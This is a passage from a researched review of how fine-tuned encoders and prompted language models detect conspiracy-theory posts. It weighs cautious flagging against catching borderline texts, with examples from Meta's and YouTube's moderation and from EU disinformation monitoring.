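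The team then ran RoBERTa on 237,637 posts from 12 conspiracy-themed forums, and it flagged 31.3 per cent of them. The test scores roughly indicate how accurate that figure is. If 30 per cent of the flags are wrong, the share of posts that promote a theory could be as low as 22 per cent. If every flag is right but the classifier misses a quarter of the conspiratorial posts, the share could be as high as 42 per cent. Correcting for both errors gives about 30 per cent (31.3 × 0.70 ÷ 0.738), which assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate in the nine forums that supplied no labelled posts. Even the upper figure is below half, so it is fairly safe to say that most posts in these forums, taken together, do not promote a theory.

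Unlabelled text can help too. Pustet and colleagues gave their German encoder further general training on text from the same domain before fine-tuning it, so that it could adapt to the vocabulary and style. This raised its F1 for conspiratorial messages from 0.75 to 0.79.

### Prompts, steps and examples

Prompting a large language model replaces most of the labelled posts with instructions. The studies in this section used four main kinds of prompt, illustrated here with invented wordings:

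| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Simple | Does this post support a conspiracy theory? Answer yes or no. |
| Definition | A post supports a conspiracy theory if it blames an event on a secret group with a hidden agenda, openly or by implication. Mentioning or criticising a theory is not support. Does this post support one? Answer yes or no. |
| Step-by-step | Pick out the main claim. Decide whether it alleges a secret plan. Decide whether the author agrees with it. Then answer yes or no. |
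| Few-shot | The resident's post about the water: yes. The reporter's post about the leaflets: no. Now label this post. |

In September 2023, Diab and colleagues tested three prompts on GPT-3.5: a simple one, the same prompt with a request for a justification, and a step-by-step one. The simple prompt did best, with an F1 of 0.726. This is effectively level with RoBERTa's 0.714, since a difference of 0.012 on 750 posts could easily be chance. Asking for a justification made almost no difference (0.723), but the step-by-step prompt lowered the score to 0.653.

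This result gives some support to judging the text as a whole, because the step-by-step prompt required the model to extract the claim first. The support is weak because GPT-3.5 may have followed the instructions badly. Adding one labelled example from each class to the step-by-step prompt raised its F1 to 0.713, and a current model would probably follow the instructions better.

Otherwise, examples helped little. For each post, the researchers picked the most similar labelled posts from each class and added one, three or five pairs to the prompt. With the justification prompt, five pairs raised recall from 76 to 86 per cent but cut precision from 69 to 59 per cent, so F1 fell slightly.

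Pustet and colleagues also got better results without examples. They drew ten random sets of 14 labelled messages, because choosing similar examples for each new message would require a large labelled collection, and a team that had one could fine-tune an encoder instead. Their comparison is not quite fair, however, because they left the definition out of the few-shot prompts to keep them short, while their best zero-shot prompt included it.

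### What a definition changes

*From Past Outbreaks to Future Threats* (Schlicht, Korenčić and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of definitions. The team assembled 10,258 tweets about Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and monkeypox. The COVID-19 tweets came from *COCO*. For the other three epidemics, the team collected conspiracy claims from research papers and from tweets that linked to unreliable websites, searched large archives for tweets similar in meaning to those claims, and had three annotators label a sample.

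A social psychologist wrote the annotators' instructions. Under these, a post explicitly supports a conspiracy theory when it blames an event on secret actors with a hidden and usually malicious purpose. The post must contain some of these elements, but it need not contain them all. A post can also support a theory implicitly, for instance by calling the epidemic a "plandemic". All other posts count as not conspiratorial, including those that only mention or criticise a theory.

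The researchers compared a prompt containing the same definition with a simple prompt in which they asked only whether the tweet supports a conspiracy theory about the disease. They used GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Llama 3 and Mixtral, and gave them no labelled examples. The definition consists largely of narrative elements, but the models only had to answer yes or no.

On the Ebola tweets, GPT-4o had a precision of 24 per cent and a recall of 96 per cent with the simple prompt. With the definition, precision rose to 50 per cent and recall fell to 82 per cent. GPT-4o caught 137 of the 142 conspiratorial tweets with the simple prompt, but it also flagged 434 harmless tweets. With the definition, it caught 117 and flagged 115 harmless tweets, which meant 319 fewer false positives and 20 more false negatives.

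That result came from the best of five wordings of the definition prompt. Averaged over all five, precision was 45 per cent, recall 88 per cent and F1 0.60. The simple prompt averaged an F1 of 0.38, so the gain does not depend on choosing the best wording. Definitions also brought large gains for GPT-4o on Zika and monkeypox.

The likely reason is that a model with a simple prompt has to rely on what "supports a conspiracy theory" usually means in its training text, which was evidently much broader than what the annotators meant. But the definition in the prompt was the one the annotators had used, so part of the gain reflects a closer match with one team's rules. Another team might count suggestive questions or leave out vague hints, and would need to write its own definition.

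COVID-19 was the exception. In the main comparison, the definition raised GPT-4o's F1 by only 0.006 and lowered Llama 3's from 0.84 to 0.83 and Mixtral's from 0.80 to 0.78. This is partly because about half of the COVID-19 tweets are conspiratorial, so flagging too many lowers F1 only slightly. A detector that flagged every tweet would still have an F1 of 0.67.

Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because the definition also removed a smaller share of the false positives on COVID-19. It reduced the number of harmless COVID-19 tweets that GPT-4o flagged from about 670 to 520, a drop of less than a quarter, compared with nearly three quarters on Ebola. Llama 3 flagged slightly more harmless COVID-19 tweets with the definition than without it. One plausible reason is that *COCO*'s annotators had labelled these tweets years earlier under a different codebook, so the new definition did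 not describe the rules they followed. Another is that the models' training text had already covered COVID-19 theories thoroughly. Schlicht and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Majority votes

A prompted model's score can depend on wording that should not matter. Schlicht and colleagues wrote the five versions of the definition prompt to mean the same thing, yet GPT-4o's F1 on the Ebola tweets ranged from 0.55 to 0.63 across them, and Mixtral's from 0.43 to 0.57. A team without labelled posts cannot tell whether it has picked a good version.

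A majority vote reduces this risk. The team runs three wordings of the prompt, or three different models, and keeps the answer that at least two of them give. This corrects a mistake that only one of the three makes, but not one that they share.

The researchers tested voting with every combination of three prompt wordings out of five. GPT-4o's F1 on Ebola stayed between 0.58 and 0.62. Voting made the result more predictable than single prompts did, but the average F1 was the same, at 0.60.

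Schlicht and colleagues recommend ensembles, their term for such votes, as the method of choice. However, a vote among three models had no clear advantage over GPT-4o alone and did slightly worse on Zika, perhaps because Mixtral was by far the weakest of the three. Using three wordings with one strong model seems at least as good. Both methods require three runs per post.

### Prompted models against encoders

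Schlicht and colleagues also fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, separately for each epidemic. The table compares the best of these with GPT-4o and the votes. The figures for prompted models are averages over different prompt wordings.

| F1 for conspiratorial tweets | Ebola | Zika | COVID-19 | Monkeypox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
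| GPT-4o, definition | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Vote of three wordings, GPT-4o, definition | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Vote of three models, definition | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| *Prevalence* | *4.7%* | *9.0%* | *50.9%* | *19.4%* |

With a definition, the prompted models did better than the encoders on monkeypox, worse on Zika and about the same on the other two. An F1 of 0.60 is nearly as high as the 0.61 that one annotator's labels reached when scored against another's on the Ebola tweets. The encoders needed hundreds or thousands of labelled tweets about each disease to reach these scores, while the prompted models needed labelled tweets only for evaluation.

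Models with equal scores can behave quite differently. On Ebola, XLNet had a precision of 61 per cent and a recall of 57 per cent, while GPT-4o with a definition averaged 45 and 88 per cent. XLNet is the better choice for a researcher who wants fewer false positives, and GPT-4o for one who wants to miss as few conspiratorial tweets as possible.

The German Telegram study supports the same conclusion. Pustet and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their encoder and their best prompted model, which was GPT-4 with an expert definition. The test set had only 345 messages, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The two models disagreed on 15 per cent of the messages, so switching from one to the other would change many individual flags even if the overall score stayed the same.

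Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, applied the comparison to speech. They collected about 1.5 million videos at least a minute long, posted in the United States between 2021 and 2023, and used hashtags to find the conspiratorial ones. They started from ten unambiguous terms, such as "illuminati", and looked for hashtags used in similar contexts. After watching five videos for each of the 197 candidates, they kept 120, including innocent-looking tags such as #radiowaves, which conspiracy theorists use to signal to one another. They found 1,363 conspiratorial videos this way, from which they estimated a lower bound of up to 1,000 posted a month.

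They then transcribed the soundtracks and gave the transcripts to small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, using simple prompts, prompts with a definition, and step-by-step prompts. The highest precision was 96 per cent, but overall the models did about as well as a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and their results varied considerably with the prompt.

Corso and colleagues adapted their prompts from those of Diab and colleagues, but asked whether the transcript "talks about" a conspiracy theory and dropped the step that checks whether the author supports it. A video that refutes a theory would also fit that wording, so the 96 per cent figure is better evidence that the models can find the topic than that they can recognise endorsement.

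All of these scores come from models that are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, although the paper that tested it came out in July 2026. The newest models in this section's studies are Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both from 2025, which Macko fine-tuned for PsyCoMark. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model from late 2026 would do. The lesson about definitions is more likely to last, because even a much better model would need a written version of the rules that a particular team of annotators followed.

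### Making labels go further

Running a large model on millions of posts is expensive, especially with three runs for each post. It is cheaper to have the large model label a few thousand posts, train an encoder on those labels, and use the encoder for the rest. Schlicht and colleagues trained encoders on labels from the three-model vote and tested them against human labels.

| F1 of RoBERTa after training on | Ebola | Zika | COVID-19 | Monkeypox |
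|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Labels from the three-model vote | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The loss is small on Ebola and COVID-19 and large on Zika, and there is a slight gain on monkeypox. This is a reasonable trade-off for a team without annotators, but the team still needs some human labels to find out whether its own case is more like monkeypox or Zika.

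The encoder also learns the large models' tendency to flag too much. In the average Ebola training set, human annotators labelled about 103 tweets conspiratorial, while the vote labelled 179. When RoBERTa was trained on the vote's labels, its precision on Ebola fell from 69 to 50 per cent and its recall rose from 49 to 67 per cent. The researchers tried to correct for the uneven classes by removing some examples of the larger class or giving them less weight in training, but neither method helped consistently. They suspect that the large models mislabel particular kinds of text, which rebalancing the classes would not fix.

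In self-training, a model supplies extra labels for its own further training. Macko used this method for PsyCoMark, with Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It involved four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,643 labelled texts, some of them altered copies, for instance in capital letters.
2. Run it on the competition's unlabelled texts and record the probability of a "Yes" for each one.
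3. Label the texts with a probability of at least 0.99 conspiratorial and those with at most 0.01 not conspiratorial, and discard the rest.
4. Add the remaining texts, about 800, to the training set and train again.

The cut-offs are strict because a wrong label in step 3 becomes training data in step 4. But the texts a model is almost certain about are mostly easy ones, so this kind of self-training adds few borderline texts, where a detector most needs to improve.

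The unlabelled texts also included the competition's test set, so the system could adapt to the texts the organisers would score it on, although it had no access to the correct answers. A monitoring group could get the same benefit only by retraining the model on each new batch of posts.

Macko's system came eighth out of 52 in the unofficial ranking, with a macro F1 of 0.78. The smallest model in the same experiments, a version of the encoder DeBERTa with fewer than half a billion parameters, reached 0.75, and the RoBERTa classifier that Marhoefer and colleagues entered reached 0.77. Macko reports that the variants, with and without self-training, had very similar scores. Neither a much larger model nor the extra labelling seems to have made much difference. There was room for improvement, since the top three teams scored between 0.86 and 0.89.

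### Training on emotion first

*ConspEmoLLM* instead starts from a model that already has some training in recognising emotion. The idea came from an analysis of *COCO*, in which conspiratorial tweets expressed more anger and fear, and less joy, than unrelated ones. But so did tweets that mentioned a theory without supporting it. Emotion may therefore be a better guide to topic than to endorsement, since someone angry about a conspiracy theory can sound much like someone angry about the supposed plot.

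The researchers fine-tuned EmoLLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already trained to rate emotions, on five conspiracy tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the ordinary Llama 2 of the same size on the same material. EmoLLaMA did better on four of the five tasks. Its F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.65 for Llama 2, in deciding whether a document is directly concerned with a conspiracy theory, and 0.71, compared with 0.68, in sorting tweets into unrelated, related and conspiratorial.

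These gains are modest, and emotion may not be the cause. EmoLLaMA had already received extra training in following instructions to classify text, which could help with any classification task. A fairer control would be a Llama 2 with the same amount of earlier training on an unrelated classification task.

The researchers also added the emotion scores to the prompt, for example "anger: 0.521, fear: 0.625". This raised the ordinary fine-tuned Llama 2's F1 on the yes-or-no document task to 0.74, the best result of any model on that task, although the test covered only 233 documents. On the task of sorting tweets into three classes, it lowered the model's F1 from 0.68 to 0.35.

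## The case for flagging only clear cases

With any detector, some texts will be doubtful, and the team has to decide whether to flag them. Supporters of caution would flag a text only if it clearly promotes a conspiracy theory, accepting that they will miss some texts that promote one less clearly. They think a false positive is worse than a missed post, because it can harm someone who has done nothing wrong, while a missed post is only one more conspiratorial post among many.

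### Critics who allege no plot

Conspiracy theorists attack governments, companies and the press, but so do many other people. In *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024*, Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024) write that treating every criticism of the official account as conspiratorial is a common mistake, especially during a pandemic or a war. They organised the PAN competition partly for this reason, and regard criticism and free discussion as key values of a democracy. One of their examples of a critical but not conspiratorial message attacks Anthony Fauci, then the White House's chief medical adviser, and complains that hospitals will fire staff who refuse a Covid vaccine. The message includes culprits, victims and harm, but the policy it attacks was public.

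Diab and colleagues read the justifications that GPT-3.5 produced in September 2023 and found that it sometimes mistook criticism for a conspiracy theory because of words such as "media". It flagged a post arguing that peer review amounts to censorship and keeps original ideas out of science, with the justification that the post assumed a deliberate effort to suppress ideas. It also flagged a bare headline, "Michael Flynn Calls for Trump to Declare Martial Law". The team's fine-tuned RoBERTa classified both correctly, and a current model might too. But a platform that hid the posts GPT-3.5 flagged would have hidden a complaint about academic publishing and a piece of news.

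The harm depends on what happens after a post is flagged. If an analyst only adds it to a total, nobody is silenced. And a higher threshold protects critics only if the detector gives false positives lower scores than correct flags. A detector that has learned to associate attacks on the media with conspiracy theories may give the post about peer review a very high score.

### Accusations that turn out to be true

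In the 1960s, a claim that the CIA was secretly drugging people would have been true, because MKULTRA was under way. The resident's post about sedatives in the water makes a similar accusation. A detector that receives only the text cannot distinguish the true accusation from the false one.

Philosophers called particularists argue from such cases that, because real conspiracies happen, people should judge each theory on its own evidence and not reject it just for alleging a conspiracy. Their opponents, the generalists, think conspiracy theories as a class are dubious enough to justify a presumption against them. For a particularist, a flag that readers take to mean "unfounded" is a mistake even when the theory is false, because nobody has looked at the evidence. Such a flag could also help real plotters by leading people to dismiss accusations without checking them.

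This is a strong argument against treating a flag as a verdict on truth, but it gives little support to a high threshold. Suppose someone had posted in the summer of 1972: "The White House sent those burglars, and now it's paying them to keep quiet." The post would have been right about Watergate, and also a very clear example of a conspiracy theory, with perpetrators, a plan and a cover-up. A detector with a high threshold would skip vaguer posts but still flag this one.

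Particularism calls for someone to examine the evidence before acting on the flag. YouTube has come closer to this than a text classifier can, by asking outside evaluators whether a video promotes "unsubstantiated conspiracy theories". Even this kind of review would not have protected the Watergate post in its first weeks, when the accusation was correct but there was little public evidence for it.

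### Pushing critics towards conspiracy groups

The organisers of the PAN competition also argue that a false positive can help to create a conspiracy theorist. They rely on social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. When others call someone a conspiracist for merely questioning a policy, they threaten that person's identity. Conspiracy groups offer the social support that would repair it, so the person joins one. If this is right, a less cautious detector helps to create some of the belief it is meant to contain, and flagging only clear cases reduces this risk.

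In support, PAN cites several social scientists who describe a full conspiratorial worldview as the last stage of a "spiritual journey" that begins with questioning orthodoxies. It also cites research which found that the amount of contact with conspiracist users was the best predictor of whether someone joined a conspiracy community.

Neither finding tests the claim. The research on contact measured whom people talked to, not whether anyone had labelled them, and people already drawn to a theory probably seek out its believers. The account of a journey also fits critics who drift towards conspiracy theories without being labelled. A better test would compare users whose posts scored just above a platform's flagging threshold with those whose posts scored just below it. The two should be much alike apart from the flag, so a difference in how many later joined conspiracy groups would suggest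 that flagging had an effect.

The mechanism also requires the person to know about the label. A removal notice or a warning attached to a post could have this effect, but a monitoring group's unpublished statistics could not. The argument is plausible for public labels and removals, but it remains a hypothesis.

### Counts that come out too high

False positives can also mislead researchers who take no action against anyone, by inflating their estimates of how common conspiracy theories are. In the test by Schlicht and colleagues, GPT-4o with the simple prompt flagged about 19 per cent of the Ebola tweets as promoting a conspiracy theory, whereas the annotators flagged 4.7 per cent.

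False positives can also hide differences. Diab and colleagues found that posts promoting a conspiracy theory tended to attract more engagement than other posts in the same forums. A study that counted every post in those forums as conspiratorial could not have found this difference.

However, this argument for caution works only for some kinds of research. When researchers estimate how common a belief is, a detector that is too strict undercounts it, which is no better than overcounting. They need to know both the false positive and false negative rates so that they can correct for them.

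Flagging only clear cases makes more sense when a single false positive can spoil a result. Tschofenig and colleagues dated each user's first endorsement of a theory from about 1,000 tweets per user. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless tweet in 1,000, and the errors fell at random, about 63 per cent of users who had never endorsed the theory would be given a date. A missed endorsement does less damage because a committed believer will usually post another.

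### Meta's higher bar for removal

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, adopted a version of the cautious position in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its automated filters would focus on illegal content and serious violations, while Meta would wait for users to report lesser ones. Meta would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed content. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The digital rights group EFF welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and hoped the lighter restrictions would extend beyond contested topics in US politics.

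According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, which would mean at least 100,000 mistakes a day. Meta then switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and required several layers of review in some cases. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the reduction had passed 75 per cent.

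These reductions are less impressive than they sound, because Meta was also removing less. A company that removes half as many posts with the same care will make half as many mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which were more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the figures are comparable, precision has improved, but by much less than 75 per cent fewer mistakes might suggest. They may not be fully comparable, since the December 2024 estimate left out action against large spam attacks.

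The downside of this caution is harder to measure. Meta does not publish recall, so the nearest substitute is the prevalence of violating content on the platform. In early 2025, prevalence barely changed for most categories. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed the second rise partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

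By the second quarter of 2026, the reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook had reached 0.20–0.21 per cent, about three times the 2024 figure. The two figures may not be comparable, because Meta changed how its reviewers label the samples used to produce them. Meta attributes the latest increase to world events.

Outside critics doubt that the stable figures mean much. SMEX, another digital rights group, points out that Meta changed its rules at the same time, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer do. In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta questioned the study's conclusions (Ynet News, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). None of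 these figures covers conspiracy theories separately. They show that a company can reduce wrongful removals by requiring more confidence before it removes a post, but not how many conspiratorial posts stay up as a result.

### Where Meta's policy stands in late 2026

In March 2026, Meta changed its most specific rule on conspiracy theories. The company announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove QAnon content when it appears together with "content-level threat signals". By that wording, a post that endorses QAnon without any sign of a threat does not qualify for removal under this rule. This caution differs from a high threshold because Meta also looks for a sign of danger, however sure a classifier is that the writer believes the theory.

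How cautious the rule is in practice depends on what counts as a threat signal. It also covers content about antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement. The Intercept (2026) reviewed internal documents and presented the rule as a new restriction on speech, because Meta can now ban users or suppress comments that combine the word "antifa" with threat signals.

Meta has meanwhile handed more decisions to language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that by June these models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. The company aims to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year. In its tests, the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10 per cent more violations. But according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely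 Broken*, staff complained to the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be true, because the models could make fewer errors on average but more on irony or political criticism.

Two cases from October 2026 show how much harm a wrongful restriction can do when timing matters. Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court, shortly before a runoff election, that Meta had restricted its reach. Meta blamed technical errors in the Brazilian case. It attributed the No Kings suspension first to unusually high activity and then to its network security systems. Neither case is known to involve the kind of error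 a conspiracy detector makes, but such an error would have the same consequences for the account holder, because restoring an account the day after a protest is too late.

Meta's position is less settled in the European Union. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, updated in June, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how far the practices announced in January 2025 apply to its products.

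### YouTube's milder penalty

A platform can also reduce the harm from false positives by making the penalty milder. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those that call the earth flat or make blatantly false claims about 9/11. The videos stay up, and people can still search for them or subscribe to the channel.

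YouTube calls much of this material "borderline", meaning that the material comes close to breaking its rules, not that it is ambiguous. A video that plainly blames the US government for the 9/11 attacks may be borderline in this sense, although no careful viewer would doubt that it promotes a conspiracy theory.

The policy had a large effect on viewing. YouTube (2019) reported that the time US viewers spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70 per cent since January. In February 2022, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said recommendations accounted for "significantly below 1%" of borderline views (Tubefilter, 2022). In June 2025, YouTube still listed reducing borderline recommendations among its principles for dealing with misinformation. It is unclear whether the policy has changed since then.

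These figures measure how much viewing fell, not how many harmless videos lost their audience. A milder penalty than removal is easier to justify on doubtful evidence, but it may also be harder to notice and contest. If YouTube stops recommending a video instead of removing it, the owner may see only a fall in views.

### Caution hidden in the labels

A platform that finds its flagging threshold too high can lower it the next day. Research teams often build in caution earlier, when they label the examples, and that is much harder to undo.

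The codebook of Diab and colleagues does not count a post as conspiratorial if its support for a theory is highly ambiguous. One such post describes a video about Covid testing in Slovakia as "cultic as hell" and adds that it ends with "papers please". The writer may suspect a plot or just dislike the testing. The standard seems looser elsewhere, for the codebook does count a post that asks how likely "they" are to force people to get vaccinated and concludes "Feels like a trap".

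Prompted models introduce another default. They reply in words, and a small program called a parser turns the reply into a label. If the reply is a refusal, or only a statement that the matter is "difficult to determine", the parser finds neither a yes nor a no. If the programmer has made "no" the default, the system treats all such texts as harmless. Some systems also resolve doubt this way in a final step. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5.2 system whose final judging step defaults to "non" when the evidence is ambiguous, which occasionally lowers recall.

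A team might train an encoder on cautious labels, set a high threshold and then have a reviewer dismiss the doubtful flags. Each decision is reasonable, but together they could make the system far more cautious than anyone intended.

Critics of cautious labelling can reply that later users of the data can read about the rule in the codebook but cannot tell which posts it affected. Diab and colleagues' posts have only two labels, and the 502 labelled non-conspiratorial include both plainly harmless posts and posts that the annotators found too ambiguous to count as conspiratorial. An encoder trained on these labels learns to treat vague support for a conspiracy theory as harmless, so lowering its threshold may not make it flag the ambiguous posts. If another team tests its detector on the same data, every ambiguous post that it flags will count as a false positive.

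Turning every "Can't tell" into a "No" could hide many uncertain cases. In PsyCoMark, it would have raised the share of "No" labels from 46.6 to 64.7 per cent. Keeping the third label lets cautious researchers count those texts as "No" and less cautious ones count them as "Yes".

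## The case for catching borderline texts

Disinformation monitors track which stories circulate and seldom remove anything, so they worry more than platforms do about what a detector misses. Those who prioritize recall want the detector to flag borderline texts too, even if many of the flags are wrong. They argue that doubtful texts can show where a theory is heading, and that a wrong flag does little harm when nobody takes the post down.

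A team can sometimes trade precision for recall just by changing the prompt. *Conspiracy Frame* tested Llama 3.3 on Telegram messages and found that a zero-shot prompt had about 9 points higher precision, while a few-shot prompt had 15 points higher recall. Their F1 scores were about equal. A platform that removes posts would probably prefer the zero-shot prompt, while a group that monitors them would probably prefer the few-shot prompt.

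### Hints, news links and half-told stories

When people assemble a conspiracy theory in pieces, as they did with Pizzagate, a detector that flags a post only if it includes a culprit, a plan and victims can miss the theory's first weeks.

Accurate texts can help spread misleading ideas. Lee, Booth and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation is not about Bad Facts*, found that far-right and fringe groups online spread their ideas partly by sharing accurate articles from established news media on a narrow range of topics. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of misinformation about the war in Ukraine, describes tweets from 2019 that may have been appropriate at the time but carried false implications when people reused them in 2022.

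Deliberate campaigns also mix real events with insinuation. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) describes Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Bild* and *The Guardian*. One of the operation's themes was that sanctions destroy the domestic economy. A post on this theme can cite a real rise in energy bills and only hint that someone in government wants it.

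Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives an idea of how much a strict count leaves out. The fact-checking organisation and its partners collected posts on five contested topics, including health and migration, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Most posts dated from October 2025. Fact-checkers then labelled 500 posts per platform and country, from a sample that favoured widely viewed posts.

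They used "borderline" for a post that feeds a misleading narrative without necessarily containing a falsehood. Their example insinuates that Jewish and Ukrainian people control the Polish government. Few careful readers would miss that accusation, so a borderline post need not be ambiguous. Still, the category includes many of the hints and selective facts that monitors are interested in.

| | Misinformation only | Misinformation and borderline | Borderline posts per 100 misinformation posts |
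|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 40.5% | about 100 |
| Facebook | 15% | 29% | about 130 |
| YouTube | 12% | 26% | about 150 |

The last column is calculated from the two percentages, which have slightly different bases. It implies that a monitor who counted only outright misinformation would miss at least half of the misleading posts on these platforms. Only some of these posts concern conspiracy theories, but the most common narrative among the false posts about migration was the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace native populations.

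### Four borderline posts

The water rumour can show what a cautious detector loses. Suppose that the following posts appear in the weeks around the resident's accusation about sedatives. The first is a rhetorical question:

> Why has half the town been nodding off since the water company opened its new pumping station?

The writer may be hinting at a plot, or may just wonder whether a virus is going round. If the post appeared three weeks before the resident's accusation and the detector dropped it, the monitor would date the rumour three weeks too late. An analyst might also wrongly conclude that the resident started the rumour.

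Another user shares a genuine news story with a pointed comment:

> "Water company postpones annual quality report." Interesting timing.

The headline is true, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct, and the comment accuses nobody. But believers could treat the delay as proof of a cover-up. Without this post, the monitor can't see which real events are feeding the rumour, and nobody tells the water company that publishing the report might help. A detector that receives only the comment has just two words to classify.

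A third user is being ironic:

> Slept eleven hours again. Thank you, water company!

A text that mentions a rumour without explaining it could be a joke or a bitter remark by someone who believes the rumour. Either way, the writer expects readers to know the story already, which suggests that it has spread. A detector that flags only clear cases would miss this evidence of how far the rumour has travelled.

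A monitor should still count such posts separately from endorsements, or a popular joke will look like a rise in belief. Science Feedback excluded humorous and satirical posts from its prevalence figures. This is simple, but it can miss propaganda presented as a joke. *Disinformation dilemma*, an article on political satire under EU law, calls protecting satire essential but acknowledges that some people use it maliciously.

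The last post makes an accusation but states no plan:

> The council knows exactly what it has done to this town. So do we.

An ambiguous post could be about sedatives in the water or about a cancelled bus route. Under the Conspiracy Frame's rule, it doesn't count because a reader cannot identify the plan. But people who have discussed the sedatives for a month don't need to spell out the plan. A detector that drops such posts undercounts the most committed believers, whose vocabulary may also have changed over that month.

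### Counting, early warning and review

None of these posts would justify accusing its writer of anything, but a rise in their number can be informative even if many of the flags are wrong. Suppose that in a normal week, ten posts hint at the water rumour. A sensitive detector catches all ten but also flags 30 harmless posts, while a strict detector catches only one and flags no harmless posts. Then the rumour spreads, and the number of hints rises to 40.

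The sensitive detector goes from 40 flags to 70, a jump that chance would almost never produce. The strict detector goes from one flag to four, but a detector that averages one flag a week will produce four or more by chance in about 2% of weeks. An analyst who follows 50 rumours would therefore see this kind of false alarm about once a week.

The example assumes that people post independently and that the number of harmless posts flagged stays near 30. If a comedian makes a popular joke about the water company, that number will jump as well. The analyst then has to read some of the flagged posts to find out what happened.

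Monitors use flags for trend counts, early warning and this kind of review. In one trend count, Science Feedback found that misinformation made up about 20 per cent of the relevant posts on TikTok in spring 2025 and about 25 per cent that October. Fact-checkers decided which posts counted as misinformation. The project used language models for other steps, such as removing irrelevant posts beforehand and grouping the false claims into narratives afterwards.

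The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, monitors foreign influence operations and provides early warning of them. In its report on 2025, the EEAS (2026) describes a new Situational Awareness Hub that uses data analysis and open-source investigation to issue warnings and coordinate responses. Its staff used what they learned from Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025 to set up monitoring in Armenia before the 2026 election there. The EEAS also trains analysts from member states who belong to its Rapid Alert System.

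Analysts of this kind rarely study a post in isolation. The EEAS's latest threat report (2026) counts 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 social media channels and websites, and focuses on patterns of behaviour. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) groups related claims into narratives because a narrative stays recognisable when people reword it. Starting from 1.35 million messages in 98 public channels, the study uses forwarding records and near-identical texts to follow stories between channels, including stories that people copied instead of forwarding.

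In all these uses, the immediate effect of a false positive is a slightly wrong total or a few lost minutes of an analyst's time. In moderation, a false positive harms the writer, who may have to appeal, as in the systems that Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. But false positives also lengthen the analysts' queue, and if it grows too long, nobody will read the early hints in time.

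### Monitoring under EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* provides a legal context for this work. The Act covers online services generally, but platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year and act to reduce them. *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, a report by the civil liberties group Liberties, covers the part of this duty that concerns public debate and elections.

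The Act's preamble calls on companies to also consider lawful information that contributes to these risks, and mentions disinformation. But Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. A platform may therefore have to assess a risk that a borderline post contributes to without having to remove the post.

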